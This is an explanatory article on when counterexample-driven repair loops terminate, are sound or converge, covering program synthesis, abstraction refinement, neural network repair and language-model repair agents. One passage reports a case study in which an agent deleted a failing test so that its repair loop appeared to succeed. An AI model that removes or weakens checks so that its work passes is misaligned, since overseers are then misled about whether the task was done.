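# When counterexample-driven fix loops for neural policies and language models terminate and converge

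## What a fix loop is and what could be guaranteed about it

A fix loop is a procedure that repeatedly finds a failure of a system and changes the system to remove it. Programmers do this by hand when they run a test suite, fix what broke and run the suite again. Computer scientists automated the procedure for ordinary programs and circuits, and for two of the automated methods they proved conditions under which the loop must stop. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) builds a program using the failures of earlier attempts. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) checks a fixed system through a simplified model and refines the model after each false alarm. Engineers now run similar loops on aircraft controllers, game-playing programs and large language models, but the proofs do not automatically apply to these systems. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust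 Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, point out that the stopping results for program synthesis assume finitely many possible inputs, while the networks they study accept infinitely many.

### From a failure to a new version

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It serves as a policy when an agent uses it to choose actions, such as a turn, a braking force or a move in a game, from what the agent observes. Training sets the parameters through many small corrections, each of which lowers the network's error on a batch of examples. Retraining resumes these corrections with new examples added. Each parameter affects the output on many inputs, so a correction aimed at one input can spoil the output on another, and this causes much of the trouble with fix loops for networks.

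A loop also needs a specification, which defines what the system must do on every input in a given set. A counterexample is an input in that set on which the current system violates the specification. ACAS Xu is a standard test case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 45 networks of 300 neurons each that issue turn advisories to aircraft to avoid collisions. Each network takes as input five numbers about the state of the aircraft. A specification for it defines a range of those numbers and the outputs that are acceptable anywhere in that range.

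In each round, the learner proposes a policy and a checker searches the specified inputs for a counterexample. If the checker finds one, the learner uses it to change the policy, and the checker searches again. If the checker finds none, the loop stops and reports success. *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Ageing-Aware Control of Li-ion Battery Systems* (2025) describes a loop of this kind for battery controllers. The learner combines several trained agents, each responsible for some of the starting conditions. The checker samples the battery's behaviour under the combined controller, and the learner retrains on the counterexamples.

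How the learner uses a counterexample matters a good deal. Boetius and colleagues treat the whole loop as an optimisation problem. Write f(θ, x) for the margin by which a network with parameters θ meets the specification on input x, so that a negative margin means a failure, and write J(θ) for a measure of how badly the network does its ordinary job. The aim is to

minimise J(θ) subject to f(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every x in the specified set.

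That set is infinite, so the learner cannot impose every constraint individually. After N rounds, the loop has N counterexamples, and the learner solves the same problem with only the constraints from those N counterexamples. The checker then looks for an input whose constraint the solution still violates, to add as the next counterexample.

Other loops add the counterexamples to the training data and retrain with a term in the training error that penalises violations. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes this approach for networks that serve as proofs about physical systems. A penalty is weaker than a constraint because the retrained network may still violate the requirement at a stored counterexample if the error falls enough elsewhere. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on training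 controllers that a checker can certify, says that doing so purely from counterexamples "remains a challenge".

### When the checker finds nothing

A verifier is a checker that finds a counterexample whenever one exists, so if it finds none, the candidate is proved correct. A falsifier may miss counterexamples, so a failed search doesn't prove correctness. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, draw the same distinction between two kinds of query. A "correctness query" returns yes only if the candidate is correct. When a "counterexample query" returns nothing, it means only that the search found no counterexample. Sometimes only counterexample queries are available, because for some problems no procedure can decide correctness.

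A typical falsifier for neural networks is projected gradient descent. It starts from an allowed input, shifts it in small steps in whichever direction lowers the margin f, and moves it back into the allowed set whenever it leaves. The method is fast, but it can get stuck at a local minimum where the margin is still positive, even though a failure exists elsewhere. SoundnessBench, a benchmark in the verification competition, contains deliberately planted counterexamples that this kind of search struggles to find. A fix loop with no better checker could stop on such a network and wrongly report success.

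Many verifiers compute guaranteed bounds on the output over a whole region of inputs, and split the region into smaller pieces wherever the bounds are too loose to reach a verdict. This takes a lot of computation. The competition's benchmarks range up to an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but its two vision transformers (relatives of the networks behind language models) have only two and three layers, because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible. A verifier may also run out of time before it finds a failure or proves that there is none, and its result for that round then gives no more assurance than a falsifier that found nothing. Verifiers can also have bugs. To catch them, Ladner and colleagues include a set of 100 synthetic problems with known answers, and they deduct 150 points for a wrong verdict and award 10 for a right one.

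The two kinds of checker work well together. Boetius and colleagues ran a falsifier until it produced no more counterexamples and only then called the verifier, which often still found a few. A third option, between these two, is to sample behaviour and conclude, with a stated confidence, that failures are rare. The battery loop ends with this sort of guarantee, which is weaker than a proof, and much weaker still if an opponent rather than chance picks the inputs.

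### A threshold between 3 and 5

In a simple example, the checker is a verifier and the system it checks is an alarm that sounds when a reading exceeds a threshold t. The alarm must stay quiet on readings up to 3 and sound on readings of 5 or more, so t must be at least 3 and less than 5.

Suppose first that the learner keeps only the newest counterexample, and sets t to 6 if that counterexample shows t is too low or to 2 if it shows t is too high. With t starting at 2, the verifier returns the reading 3, on which the alarm wrongly sounds, and the learner moves t to 6. The alarm is now correctly quiet on 3 but wrongly quiet on 5. The verifier returns 5, and the learner moves t back to 2, which fixes the failure on 5 but restores the one on 3. The threshold alternates between 2 and 6 forever. This is oscillation, in which the loop returns to failures it had already removed. It happens here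 even though every counterexample is genuine and every change removes the failure that prompted it.

A learner that keeps both counterexamples, the readings 3 and 5, must choose a t that handles both. It picks the midpoint, t = 4. The verifier finds no further counterexample, and the loop stops at its third proposal.

A learner can stay consistent with every past counterexample without storing them all. For the alarm, it needs to store only the highest reading known to require quiet and the lowest known to require sound. Jha and Seshia define a similar learner with finite memory, which works from its previous candidate, the latest answers and a fixed amount of extra storage. Each new candidate must still agree with every example so far.

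This generally does not hold when the learner is a language model. *AutoCedar* (2026), which describes a system that pairs a language model with a verifier to write access-control rules, explains why. A classical learner can remove refuted candidates from its search space by construction. A language model receives the counterexamples as text and tries again, so its next attempt can repeat an earlier failure.

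### Stopping, being right and settling down

Four properties are desirable in a fix loop. Termination means the loop stops after finitely many rounds. Soundness means that if the loop stops and reports success, the system meets the specification. Completeness means that if some candidate meets the specification, the loop finds one. Convergence means successive versions approach a limit, which may or may not meet the specification. A loop that stops converges trivially, since its last version never changes again, but otherwise having one property does not guarantee the others.

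The oscillating alarm is sound and nothing else. It never reports success, so it never reports success falsely.

The loop can terminate without being sound if the verifier is replaced with a falsifier that tries only the reading 3. At t = 6 the falsifier finds no counterexample, so the loop stops with an alarm that fails on 5. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), a case study of language-model agents that write and repair software tests, reports a similar case. One scenario kept failing until the seventh retry, when the test case was deleted and the loop appeared to converge.

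A cap on the number of rounds also guarantees termination. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) describes such caps as the usual guard against endless or oscillating repairs in language-model tools. A loop that returns an error when it hits its cap can still be sound, but it is not complete, because one more round might have produced a correct version. More rounds might also never produce one. In the test-repair study, 113 consecutive reports each used up all 16 permitted retries without yielding a test that would run.

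A loop can be complete without always terminating. An example is a learner that tries t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, checking each value with a verifier. Under the original requirement, it stops at 3. If the alarm must instead stay quiet on 3.2 and go off on 3.8, no whole number fits, and the learner counts upward forever. The loop is still sound, and it is still complete because it finds a correct whole number whenever there is one. If the candidates are limited to the whole numbers from 0 to 10, and the loop returns the last one as a success when all have failed, it is complete and terminates but is unsound.

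Convergence can be the least meaningful of the four, because a loop can converge to a parameter value that still violates the specification. In a small example from Boetius and colleagues, the "network" computes θ − x, with a single parameter θ and inputs x from 0 to 1. Its output must never be negative, so θ must be at least 1. The learner always picks the θ closest to zero that satisfies every stored counterexample, so it starts at 0. Suppose the verifier returns x = 1/2 − 1/(N + 2) in round N, which gives 1/6, 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on. Each value is a failure when it appears, and the learner raises θ to exactly that value. θ therefore converges to 1/2 and never reaches the required 1. The loop isn't oscillating, since no old failure returns, but it never terminates because every round produces a new one.

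Much of the theory uses "converge" in a stronger sense. When Löding, Madhusudan and Neider (2015) discuss finite time in *Abstract Learning Frameworks for Synthesis*, they say a learner converges if it reaches a correct candidate after finitely many rounds. Jha and Seshia say a learner converges if it settles permanently on a correct program. The creeping parameter does not converge in either sense.

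### Five questions to ask of a loop

What a particular loop can promise depends on the answers to these questions.

1. Is the set of candidates or inputs finite or otherwise bounded? If there are finitely many candidates and the learner never repeats a refuted one, the wrong ones eventually run out. An infinite set can still be manageable if the learner searches it in a suitable order: the learner that counts 0, 1, 2 has infinitely many candidates, but only finitely many come before the first correct one. Strictly speaking, a network's parameters on a computer also take finitely many values, though far too many for the argument to give a useful limit. Unbounded inputs bring a danger of their own. Boetius and colleagues construct a small network for which every repair pushes the parameter upward and the next counterexample lies further up still, while the correct values all lie in the other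 direction.

2. Does the checker miss failures? A missed failure threatens soundness. A false report does a different kind of damage, because it can eliminate a correct candidate: if the checker wrongly rejected every t between 3 and 5, the alarm's learner would have nothing left to find. Löding and colleagues call a checker honest if its feedback never excludes a correct candidate. Honesty does not require great power. *Invariant Synthesis for Incomplete Verification Engines* (2017) deals with checkers that cannot prove every correct candidate correct, and shows that the search still makes progress as long as their feedback rules out nothing that they could have proved.

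3. Are old counterexamples kept and still satisfied? These are two conditions, and a loop that retrains on a growing pile of failures may meet only the first. *Self-evolving network verifiers* (2026) describes a loop that enforces both. A language model edits a program that analyses computer networks, and after each edit the loop re-runs the entire collection of test scenarios, so that a fix for one feature cannot quietly undo another. Passing the collection does not end the loop, since it certifies the program only on the scenarios in it. A second agent first tries to produce a scenario that the collection lacks.

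4. Does a correct candidate exist? The specification may contradict itself, or the network may be too small to satisfy it. With finitely many candidates the loop can exhaust them and announce that none is correct. With infinitely many, a long run of failures looks the same whether the answer is a few rounds away or does not exist, as with the learner that counts upward in search of a whole number between 3.2 and 3.8.

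5. Does each round make a minimum amount of progress? The network θ − x passes on every other count. Its inputs are bounded, its verifier misses nothing, the learner satisfies all the old counterexamples, and θ = 1 is correct. The loop fails to stop because its steps shrink, from 1/6 to 1/12 to 1/20 and so on. Had every round raised θ by at least 0.01, the loop would have finished within 100 rounds, and had the verifier returned x = 1, the most-violating counterexample, a single repair would have been enough. Many practical loops have no such measure at all. The agents in the test-repair study had only the outcome of re-running a test to go on, and could not tell a step forward from a step sideways.

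## Program synthesis and model checking: where the guarantees come from

CEGIS began as a way to finish half-written programs. A programmer writes a sketch, which is a program with some details left blank, and specifies what the finished program must do, often by supplying a simpler, slower program that already does it. A tool then fills in the blanks. Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues introduced the SKETCH language for this purpose in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (2006). In Solar-Lezama's *Program Sketching* (2012), the learner is a SAT solver, which either finds values that satisfy a logical formula or proves that none exist. The checker is a bounded model checker, which examines every run of the candidate up to a fixed length, so it counts as a verifier only for programs whose runs all fit within that length.

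Suppose the sketch is a·x + b, where a and b can each be any whole number from 0 to 15, and the result must equal 3x + 5 for every whole number x from 0 to 255. The learner starts with a = 0 and b = 0, and the verifier returns the counterexample x = 0, where the output should be 5. This rules out the 240 of 256 candidates in which b is not 5. The learner then tries a = 0 and b = 5, and the verifier returns x = 1, where the output should be 8. Only a = 3 and b = 5 fits both counterexamples, so the learner tries it next and the verifier accepts it.

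### Counting candidates and counting inputs

With n candidates, a loop like this must stop, because each counterexample removes at least the candidate that produced it. If one of the candidates is correct, the loop meets at most n − 1 counterexamples. The argument is short, but it relies on five assumptions:

- The set of candidates is finite, and neither it nor the specification changes during the loop.
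- The verifier always finishes, and it returns a counterexample whenever the candidate is wrong.
- Every counterexample is genuine, so none of them removes a correct candidate.
- The learner never proposes a candidate that fails on a stored counterexample.
- The learner finds a remaining candidate whenever there is one, and otherwise reports that none is left.

A SAT solver satisfies the last two. The stored counterexamples become part of its formula, so it cannot return values that violate them, and if no values fit, it proves that none do. The loop can then legitimately end in failure, an outcome Tripakis labels "no program exists" in a university course diagram.

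The loop must also stop if there are only m possible inputs, even with infinitely many candidates. Each candidate the learner proposes satisfies every stored counterexample, so each new counterexample is an input not yet stored. If the loop runs for m rounds, the store holds every input, and a candidate that handles all of them is correct. The other assumptions still apply, but the last one is harder to meet because a search for a consistent candidate among infinitely many may never finish.

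When both sets are finite, the smaller bound applies. For the sketch above, that bound is 255 counterexamples, and the loop needed two. The oscillating alarm's loop used only two candidates, but it ran forever because its learner violated the rule about stored counterexamples.

### Why finiteness is little help for a network

A small network with 1,000 32-bit weights has 2^32000 candidates, a number with 9,633 digits. A loop that had checked a billion candidates per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^27 of them. Counting inputs instead of candidates also gives a bound too large to be practical. The five 32-bit inputs of an ACAS Xu network allow 2^160 combinations, or about 10^48.

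One counterexample usually rules out a great many networks at once, just as x = 0 ruled out 240 candidates for the sketch. Simple arithmetic gives that number for the sketch, but there is usually no comparable calculation for a network. Without one, the only guarantee is that each round rules out at least one candidate.

Retraining by gradient descent may produce a model that still fails on a counterexample in its training data. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, and training picks the θ with the smallest total squared error. The data contain 1,000 examples with the target value 2, while the specification requires θ to be at least 3. Training gives θ = 2, the verifier returns a counterexample, and the loop adds one example with the target value 4. Retraining gives θ = 2,004/1,001, or about 2.002, which still fails on the same input. If the loop stores each counterexample only once,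 the training data no longer change, so every later retraining gives 2.002 again. The loop never stops, even though there are finitely many candidates, the verifier is perfect and a correct θ exists. If the loop adds another copy each time the counterexample returns, θ reaches 3 after 1,000 copies.

Counting candidates is therefore not enough to prove termination for loops that change a network's weights or use cutting planes to find stability proofs for controllers.

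### Infinitely many programs

Jha and Seshia examine how much of the guarantee remains when there are infinitely many candidates and infinitely many inputs. They represent each program as a set of natural numbers, one for each behaviour it allows. The learner receives a stream of examples that eventually includes every behaviour the target program allows. After each proposal, the verifier may also return a behaviour that the proposal wrongly allows. The learner succeeds if it settles permanently on the target, even if nothing indicates that it has.

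Nothing guarantees success in this setting, but counterexamples make it possible in cases where correct examples alone do not. *Are There Good Mistakes?* (Jha and Seshia, 2014) gives a simple case, restated here with numbers. The target is either the set of all numbers or the set of all numbers except one. A learner that sees only numbers in the set can never tell which, because a number it has not seen may be excluded or may just not have come up yet. With a verifier, the learner can propose "all numbers". If the verifier returns 7 as a counterexample, the target is all numbers except 7, and if it finds no counterexample, the proposal was right.

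Better-chosen counterexamples might plausibly let a loop solve more problems. In an example from the same paper, a learner has to find a square on a grid of whole numbers, with corners at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and starts by accepting every point. A verifier that always returns the wrongly accepted point closest to the centre could return (0, 2), (0, −2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0), which together determine the boundary. A verifier that can return any wrongly accepted point might start with one a million steps from the centre.

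Jha and Seshia nevertheless prove that minimal counterexamples add no power. When the verifier returns some number c, the learner can find the smallest counterexample itself by testing the numbers below c one at a time, each with a proposal that allows only that number. This takes at most c extra queries and assumes that the verifier will check such one-number proposals. The result covers only whether the loop eventually succeeds, not how long it takes. It also requires that only finitely many natural numbers lie below c. No such search is available on the interval from 0 to 1, and for the network θ − x the choice of counterexample decided whether the loop stopped at all.

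Restricting the verifier reduces what the learner can synthesize. For example, a tool that tests only short runs reports only counterexamples below some fixed size. If the limit is 100 and the target is "all numbers except 1,000", the verifier never returns 1,000, and the learner must rely on correct examples alone. More memory does not help, because the learner never receives the counterexample it needs.

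Engineers often simulate a system only for as long as its longest known correct run. Jha and Seshia model this with a verifier that reports only counterexamples smaller than the largest correct example seen so far. A learner with unlimited memory can do strictly less with this verifier than with an unrestricted one. For instance, if the target is "all numbers up to k" for some k, every wrong number is larger than every right one, so the verifier never reports a counterexample.

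With limited memory, neither verifier is better in every case. Jha and Seshia construct a class containing infinite sets of powers of two, and finite sets of powers of two and their triples, with at least one triple. As long as only powers of two arrive, the learner has to guess an infinite set, and it cannot store all the powers it has seen. When a triple arrives, the target must be finite, and the learner has to recover the examples it did not store. With an unrestricted verifier it can test numbers one by one, but it cannot tell when to stop. The restricted verifier's replies depend on the largest example so far, so the learner can work out from them how large that example was, test every number up to that size, and then settle on an answer. This result requires a strict reading of "limited memory", since a learner that could store one number of any size would simply record the largest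 example.

### How many counterexamples it takes

When there are finitely many candidates, the loop is certain to stop, and the remaining question is how soon. Jha and Seshia show that finishing with the fewest possible queries is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Their proof relates the task to set cover, the NP-hard problem of choosing the fewest sets that together cover a list of items. In this case, each set contains the wrong candidates that one input refutes, and the ideal loop would use the fewest inputs that together refute every wrong candidate.

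They also relate the number of rounds to the teaching dimension, a measure from learning theory. Each target requires some minimum number of labelled examples to rule out every other candidate. The teaching dimension is the largest of these minimums over all targets in the class.

For example, a class of 10,000 locks, each opened by a different four-digit code, has a teaching dimension of 1, because showing the code that works is enough to identify the lock. Adding a lock that never opens raises the teaching dimension to 10,000, the highest possible for a class of 10,001 candidates. To identify that lock, a teacher has to show all 10,000 codes failing, because the lock opened by any omitted code would still be possible.

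According to Jha and Seshia's theorem, the number of examples a loop needs for its hardest target is at least the teaching dimension. This bound holds when the examples alone must identify the target, but it fails if the verifier's approval also counts as information, as it does in ordinary CEGIS. For example, a learner that first proposes the lock that never opens will either get approval or receive the working code as its counterexample. It therefore needs at most one counterexample, although the teaching dimension is 10,000.

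The teaching dimension can also greatly underestimate how many counterexamples a loop needs, because it assumes the examples are chosen to help the learner. With the original 10,000 locks, if the learner wrongly proposes the lock for 0000, the verifier may return 0000 itself, a code that opens the proposed lock but not the real one. This removes only one candidate. If the verifier always answers this way, the loop can take 9,999 counterexamples even though the teaching dimension is 1, so the crude bound from counting candidates is sometimes exact.

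### CEGAR: refining a model of a fixed system

Model checking determines whether any run of a complete system, such as a circuit design, violates a specification. The difficulty is the number of states, which doubles with every extra bit of memory. An abstraction reduces that number by grouping states and treating each group as one state. The abstract model has a step from group A to group B whenever some state in A has a step to some state in B, so it allows every run of the real system and possibly others. If no run of the abstract model violates the specification, no run of the real system does either. But a violation in the abstract model may be an artefact of the grouping, in which case the counterexample is called spurious.

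*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) illustrates this with a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The specification requires that the light always eventually returns to red. An abstraction that merges green and yellow into one state, "go", has a step from "go" to itself, because green leads to yellow. The abstract light can therefore stay on "go" forever, which violates the specification. The real light can't do this, so the counterexample is spurious. Splitting "go" back into green and yellow removes it, and the check then succeeds.

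In larger systems, the loop has to determine which group of states to split. Clarke and colleagues use an example with twelve states in four groups of three, where the abstract counterexample passes through the groups in order. The checker follows this path in the real system and records which states it can reach. It can start anywhere in {1, 2, 3} and reach all of {4, 5, 6}, but in the third group it reaches only state 9, which has no step into the fourth. The abstract model has a step there because state 7, in the same group as 9, leads to the fourth group, but no run along this path reaches 7. The refinement therefore separates 7 from 9. State 8 is neither reachable nor connected to the fourth group, so it could go with either. Finding the split that creates the fewest new groups is NP-hard, so Clarke and colleagues use a fast method that puts states like 8 with 7 and may create more groups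 than necessary.

The proof that this loop ends is also a counting argument. Every refinement splits a group into smaller non-empty ones, and no later step merges them again. A system with N states therefore allows at most N − 1 splits. After N − 1 splits, each group holds a single state, so the abstract model is the real system and spurious counterexamples are impossible. The loop therefore ends with either a proof or a genuine counterexample. Clarke and colleagues state the theorem for specifications whose violations are either a path or a path that ends in a cycle. The theorem also requires that the abstract check always finishes and that the system stays the same.

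In practice the loop can stop long before it reaches that bound. Clarke and colleagues applied it to the design of a Fujitsu multimedia processor, which had roughly 10,000 lines of code and about 500 bits of memory, and so up to 2^500 states. Two leading model checkers of the time failed on the design, but the loop finished after three refinements and found a previously unknown bug.

### Systems with infinitely many states

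A program with unbounded integers has infinitely many states, so splitting groups could continue forever, but it does not have to, because many states may behave identically. Two states are bisimilar if they agree on every fact the specification mentions and each step from either state has a matching step from the other, such that the resulting states are also bisimilar. Merging all bisimilar states gives the bisimulation quotient. For example, a counter that goes up by one forever has infinitely many states. If the specification mentions only whether the count is even, all the even states are bisimilar to each other, and so are all the odd ones, so the quotient has two states. A finite quotient can replace the finite list of states in the earlier argument, because only finitely many groups of states need to be separated.

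Software tools usually group program states using predicates, which are yes-or-no conditions on the program's variables such as "y ≥ 0". States that satisfy the same predicates share a group, so k predicates create at most 2^k groups. A refinement adds predicates, and Rümmer (2025), in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification*, describes a common way to find them. When a counterexample is spurious, a theorem prover can show that its sequence of steps is impossible. For each point along the path, the tool extracts from that proof a condition that follows from the steps before the point and contradicts the steps after it. Adding these conditions as predicates rules out every abstract path of the same length to an error. Error paths of other lengths may remain, and a program with a loop can have infinitely many path lengths.

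*Predicate Abstraction with Under-Approximation Refinement* (Păsăreanu, Pelánek and Visser, 2007) analyzes a variant of this method that executes the real program and uses the groups only to skip states in the same group as one already visited. Every error it finds is therefore genuine. The search adds predicates whenever a theorem prover cannot confirm that all states in a group behave alike. The paper proves that this search eventually finds any reachable error and that, if the reachable part of the bisimulation quotient is finite, it also eventually builds a finite model bisimilar to the program. Neither result implies that the loop stops, because it may build such a model without detecting that the model is bisimilar.

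They demonstrate the gap with a program that has one reachable state. Its variables x, y and a position marker pc all start at 0, and it has two rules:

- If pc = 0 and y ≥ 0, replace y with y + x.
- If pc = 0 and y < 0, set pc to 1.

The task is to show that pc never becomes 1. Since x is 0, the first rule replaces 0 with 0 forever, so nothing changes. A person sees this at once, and a model checker quickly confirms it by running the program.

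The refinement loop starts with the predicate y ≥ 0, which determines the rule that applies. It then checks whether y ≥ 0 still holds after one step from any state that satisfies it. This requires y + x ≥ 0, which y ≥ 0 does not guarantee, so the loop adds y + x ≥ 0 as a predicate. Preserving the new predicate requires y + 2x ≥ 0, then y + 3x ≥ 0, and so on. No finite number of these predicates is enough, because after the loop has added everything up to y + kx ≥ 0, the state x = −1, y = k satisfies every predicate but violates the last one after one step.

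All the states that cause this problem are unreachable, because x is never −1, but the loop keeps refining them because its predicates do not record that x is 0. The reachable part of the quotient has one state, but the whole quotient is infinite because, from x = −1, each starting value of y takes a different number of steps to become negative. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that if ordinary CEGAR derives predicates in this way, it produces the same endless list of predicates, with a new spurious counterexample each time.

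To fix this, they watch for a step that the theorem prover fails to confirm for several iterations in a row, then add predicates that describe the actual state, here x = 0 and y = 0. The group then contains only states that lead back into it, and the loop stops. They prove that with this rule the loop terminates for every program with finitely many reachable states.

### Where the predicates come from

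No refinement method can terminate on every correct program, because checking programs with unbounded variables is undecidable. *Relative Completeness of Abstraction Refinement for Software Model Checking* (Ball, Podelski and Rajamani, 2002) therefore compares refinement with an idealised method that works backwards from the error, computing one step at a time a formula for the states that can lead there. On a program with loops, the formula may keep growing. After each step, an oracle that always guesses well may drop conditions from the formula, for example replacing "x ≥ 0 and x ≤ n" with "x ≥ 0", so that it covers more states and stops changing.

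Ball and colleagues prove that whenever some sequence of guesses lets this method prove a program correct, a refinement loop without an oracle also proves it correct, provided the loop collects its predicates by working backwards from the error. The loop's abstract model covers every combination of the collected predicates, including those that omit a condition, so the loop does not have to guess which conditions to drop. A second theorem extends the result to loops that search forwards from the start of the program, as long as they still collect predicates backwards.

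Whether refinement terminates can depend on whether it works forwards or backwards, as one of their examples shows. A program sets x to 0 and increases it while x ≥ 0, so the loop never ends. After the loop come a test that y = 25, a test that y ≠ 25, a second loop and then an error. No run can pass both tests, so the error is unreachable. Refinement that collects predicates forwards gets stuck in the first loop, producing x = 0, x = 1, x = 2 and so on. Refinement that works backwards from the error reaches the two contradictory tests after a few steps, which is enough to prove the error unreachable.

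The theorem is relative, so it gives no guarantee for programs on which the oracle also fails. But it shows that a loop can run forever on an easy problem because of which facts it learns from each failure, even though all of them are true.

### What changes when the system itself changes

When CEGAR finds a genuine counterexample, it reports the counterexample and stops, without repairing the system. It changes only its own model of the system, so its progress accumulates. A distinction between two groups of states remains valid because the states do not change. In the method of Păsăreanu and colleagues, a new predicate can make the search miss a state that it reached in the previous iteration, but the list of predicates only grows, and the search still converges on the right answer.

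CEGIS does change its candidate, but it accumulates progress in its stored counterexamples. Because the specification is fixed, each counterexample remains a valid test of every later candidate, so the set of candidates that pass all the tests can only shrink.

A patch to a trained network has neither advantage by default. Suppose a verifier divides the input range into 100 regions, proves 99 of them safe and finds a failure in the last. Retraining on that failure changes weights that affect all 100 regions, so the 99 proofs no longer apply. The failure remains useful as a test only if the learner is required to pass it. A similar problem arises when an engineer uses CEGAR to find a bug, fixes the design and runs CEGAR again. Each run on a finite design ends, but the theorem does not limit the number of runs.

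The guarantee carries over to neural networks when the network stays fixed. In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2020) use CEGAR to check whether a network's output can exceed a given limit. They first split neurons into copies, so that raising a copy's value either only raises the output or only lowers it. They then merge neurons to obtain a smaller network whose output is always at least as high as the original's. If the smaller network stays within the limit, so does the original. If the verifier finds an input on which the smaller network exceeds the limit, the loop runs the original on that input. If the original stays within the limit, the counterexample is spurious, and the loop undoes some of the merges.

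For example, a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 might add the outputs of two neurons, max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). The sum is the distance between the inputs, which never exceeds 1. The merged neuron uses the larger of the two weights on each input, which gives x₁ + x₂, and its output is doubled because it replaces two neurons. When the verifier checks whether the output can exceed 2, it finds that the merged network outputs 4 when both inputs are 1. The original network outputs 0 there, so the counterexample is spurious. Undoing the merge restores the original network, which passes.

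At worst, the loop undoes every merge and ends at the original network, apart from the harmless splitting into copies. The number of neurons therefore limits the number of refinements, and it is far smaller than 2^32000. The verifier must still finish each check. In the worst case, the last check is as hard as verifying the original network directly, and the earlier checks are wasted effort. Elboher and colleagues combined the method with an existing verifier, Marabou, and improved its performance on ACAS Xu networks.

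*Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) presents a method that reduces repeated verification. It records the parts of the search in which the verifier has already shown the merged network to be safe, and skips them after a refinement. This is valid because undoing a merge never raises the output, so a region that was within the limit stays within it. Retraining can raise the output anywhere, so the verifier would have to check those regions again.

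## Repairing a neural network against a formal specification

The ACAS Xu networks are the usual test case for network repair. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) explains that engineers first used neural networks in this family of systems to replace lookup tables of several gigabytes. Each ACAS Xu network scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the one with the lowest score. One property in the specification requires that "clear of conflict" never get the highest score, which would make it the least recommended advisory, when the other aircraft is at least 55,948 feet away and much slower. Of the 45 networks, 34 violate this property in some of these encounters.

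Repairing such a network means changing its weights until the property holds for every encounter it covers, with as little damage as possible to the advice in other encounters. Boetius and colleagues describe repair as an optimisation problem, in which the quantity to minimise, J(θ), may be the training error or the distance between the new weights and the old. For the property above, the margin f(θ, x) can be the highest of the other four scores minus the score for "clear of conflict".

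The loop works through the infinite list of constraints one counterexample at a time, so its progress depends on which counterexamples the verifier returns. Boetius and colleagues distinguish optimal verifiers, which return the most-violating counterexample (the x with the lowest f), from early-exit verifiers, which return the first counterexample they find. Both kinds can certify a correct network.

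If the loop stops, its last candidate is a correct network with the lowest possible objective value. The learner chose it as the minimum over all networks that satisfy the stored constraints, and every correct network satisfies those constraints, so none can have a lower value. This holds for either kind of verifier, but it assumes that the learner finds a global minimum. A learner that finds only a local minimum gets a locally optimal repair.

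### Models for which the loop must stop

Boetius and colleagues prove termination for models whose margin f is linear in the input, provided the verifier is optimal and the input set is a closed convex polytope, such as a box. A linear function on a polytope takes its lowest value at a corner, so the most-violating counterexample is always a corner. There are finitely many corners, and the learner never proposes a candidate that fails on a stored one, so the loop must end. With five inputs, each confined to an interval, the box has 32 corners, so the loop produces at most that many counterexamples. For an image of 784 pixels the limit is 2^784, which is too large to help predict how long the loop will run.

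The cost J can be any function, and f need not be linear in the parameters. The theorem therefore covers linear regression, linear support vector machines and deep networks without nonlinear units, as long as the specification is also linear.

A similar proof works for a single neuron, which applies a function that never decreases, such as max(0, z), to a weighted sum of its inputs. As one input increases while the others stay fixed, the output either never falls or never rises. We can therefore take any worst input in a box and move each coordinate in turn to one end of its range without raising the margin, which gives a corner that is just as bad. The proof requires the verifier to return a corner when several inputs tie for worst.

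This argument fails even for a network with two neurons. The network max(0, x − θ) + max(0, θ − x) computes the distance between x and θ, and its output is lowest at x = θ. This point can be anywhere in the input range and moves whenever the learner changes θ, so the possible worst inputs no longer form a fixed, finite list.

### Unbounded inputs and the open case

If the inputs are unbounded, an optimal verifier does not guarantee termination. Boetius and colleagues prove this with a network that, in its simplest form, has one parameter θ and the requirement

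max(0, θ − x) + max(0, −θ) − 1 ≥ 0 for every real number x.

The cost is max(0, −θ), which is zero for any θ ≥ 0. Suppose the learner starts at θ = 0. Every x ≥ 0 is then an equally bad counterexample, with a margin of −1. If the verifier returns x = 0, the learner can fix it with θ ≥ 1 at zero cost, or with θ ≤ −1 at a cost of at least 1. It picks θ = 1, the verifier returns x = 1, and the learner moves to θ = 2. The correct values are θ ≤ −1, so each patch moves θ further from a solution. Each patch also moves θ by at least 1, so a minimum step size does not guarantee termination when θ is unbounded.

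The full version of the example has two parameters, and some runs stop because the learner happens to set one of them to exactly zero. A learner that follows gradients would not reach even the second candidate, because the margin is flat around the counterexample and its slope does not indicate which way to move.

Practical specifications usually have bounded inputs, and Boetius and colleagues leave that case open for full networks. Counterexamples in a bounded set cannot run off to infinity, but they need not be corners either. A small example, which is not from their paper, shows that bounded inputs and an optimal verifier are not sufficient if one parameter appears in several places. Let the network compute

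|x − θ| − (1 − θ)/2

for x from 0 to 1, with θ allowed from 0 to 2. Two neurons produce the absolute value, as above. The output must never be negative, which requires θ ≥ 1, and the learner prefers the smallest θ. At θ = 0 the worst input is x = 0, and fixing it requires θ = 1/3. The worst input is then 1/3, which requires θ = 5/9, and then 5/9, which requires 19/27. Each patch removes a third of the remaining distance to 1, so the loop never arrives. The example does not settle the open question, because θ sets three biases at once, whereas in ordinary repair the learner can adjust every weight and bias separately.

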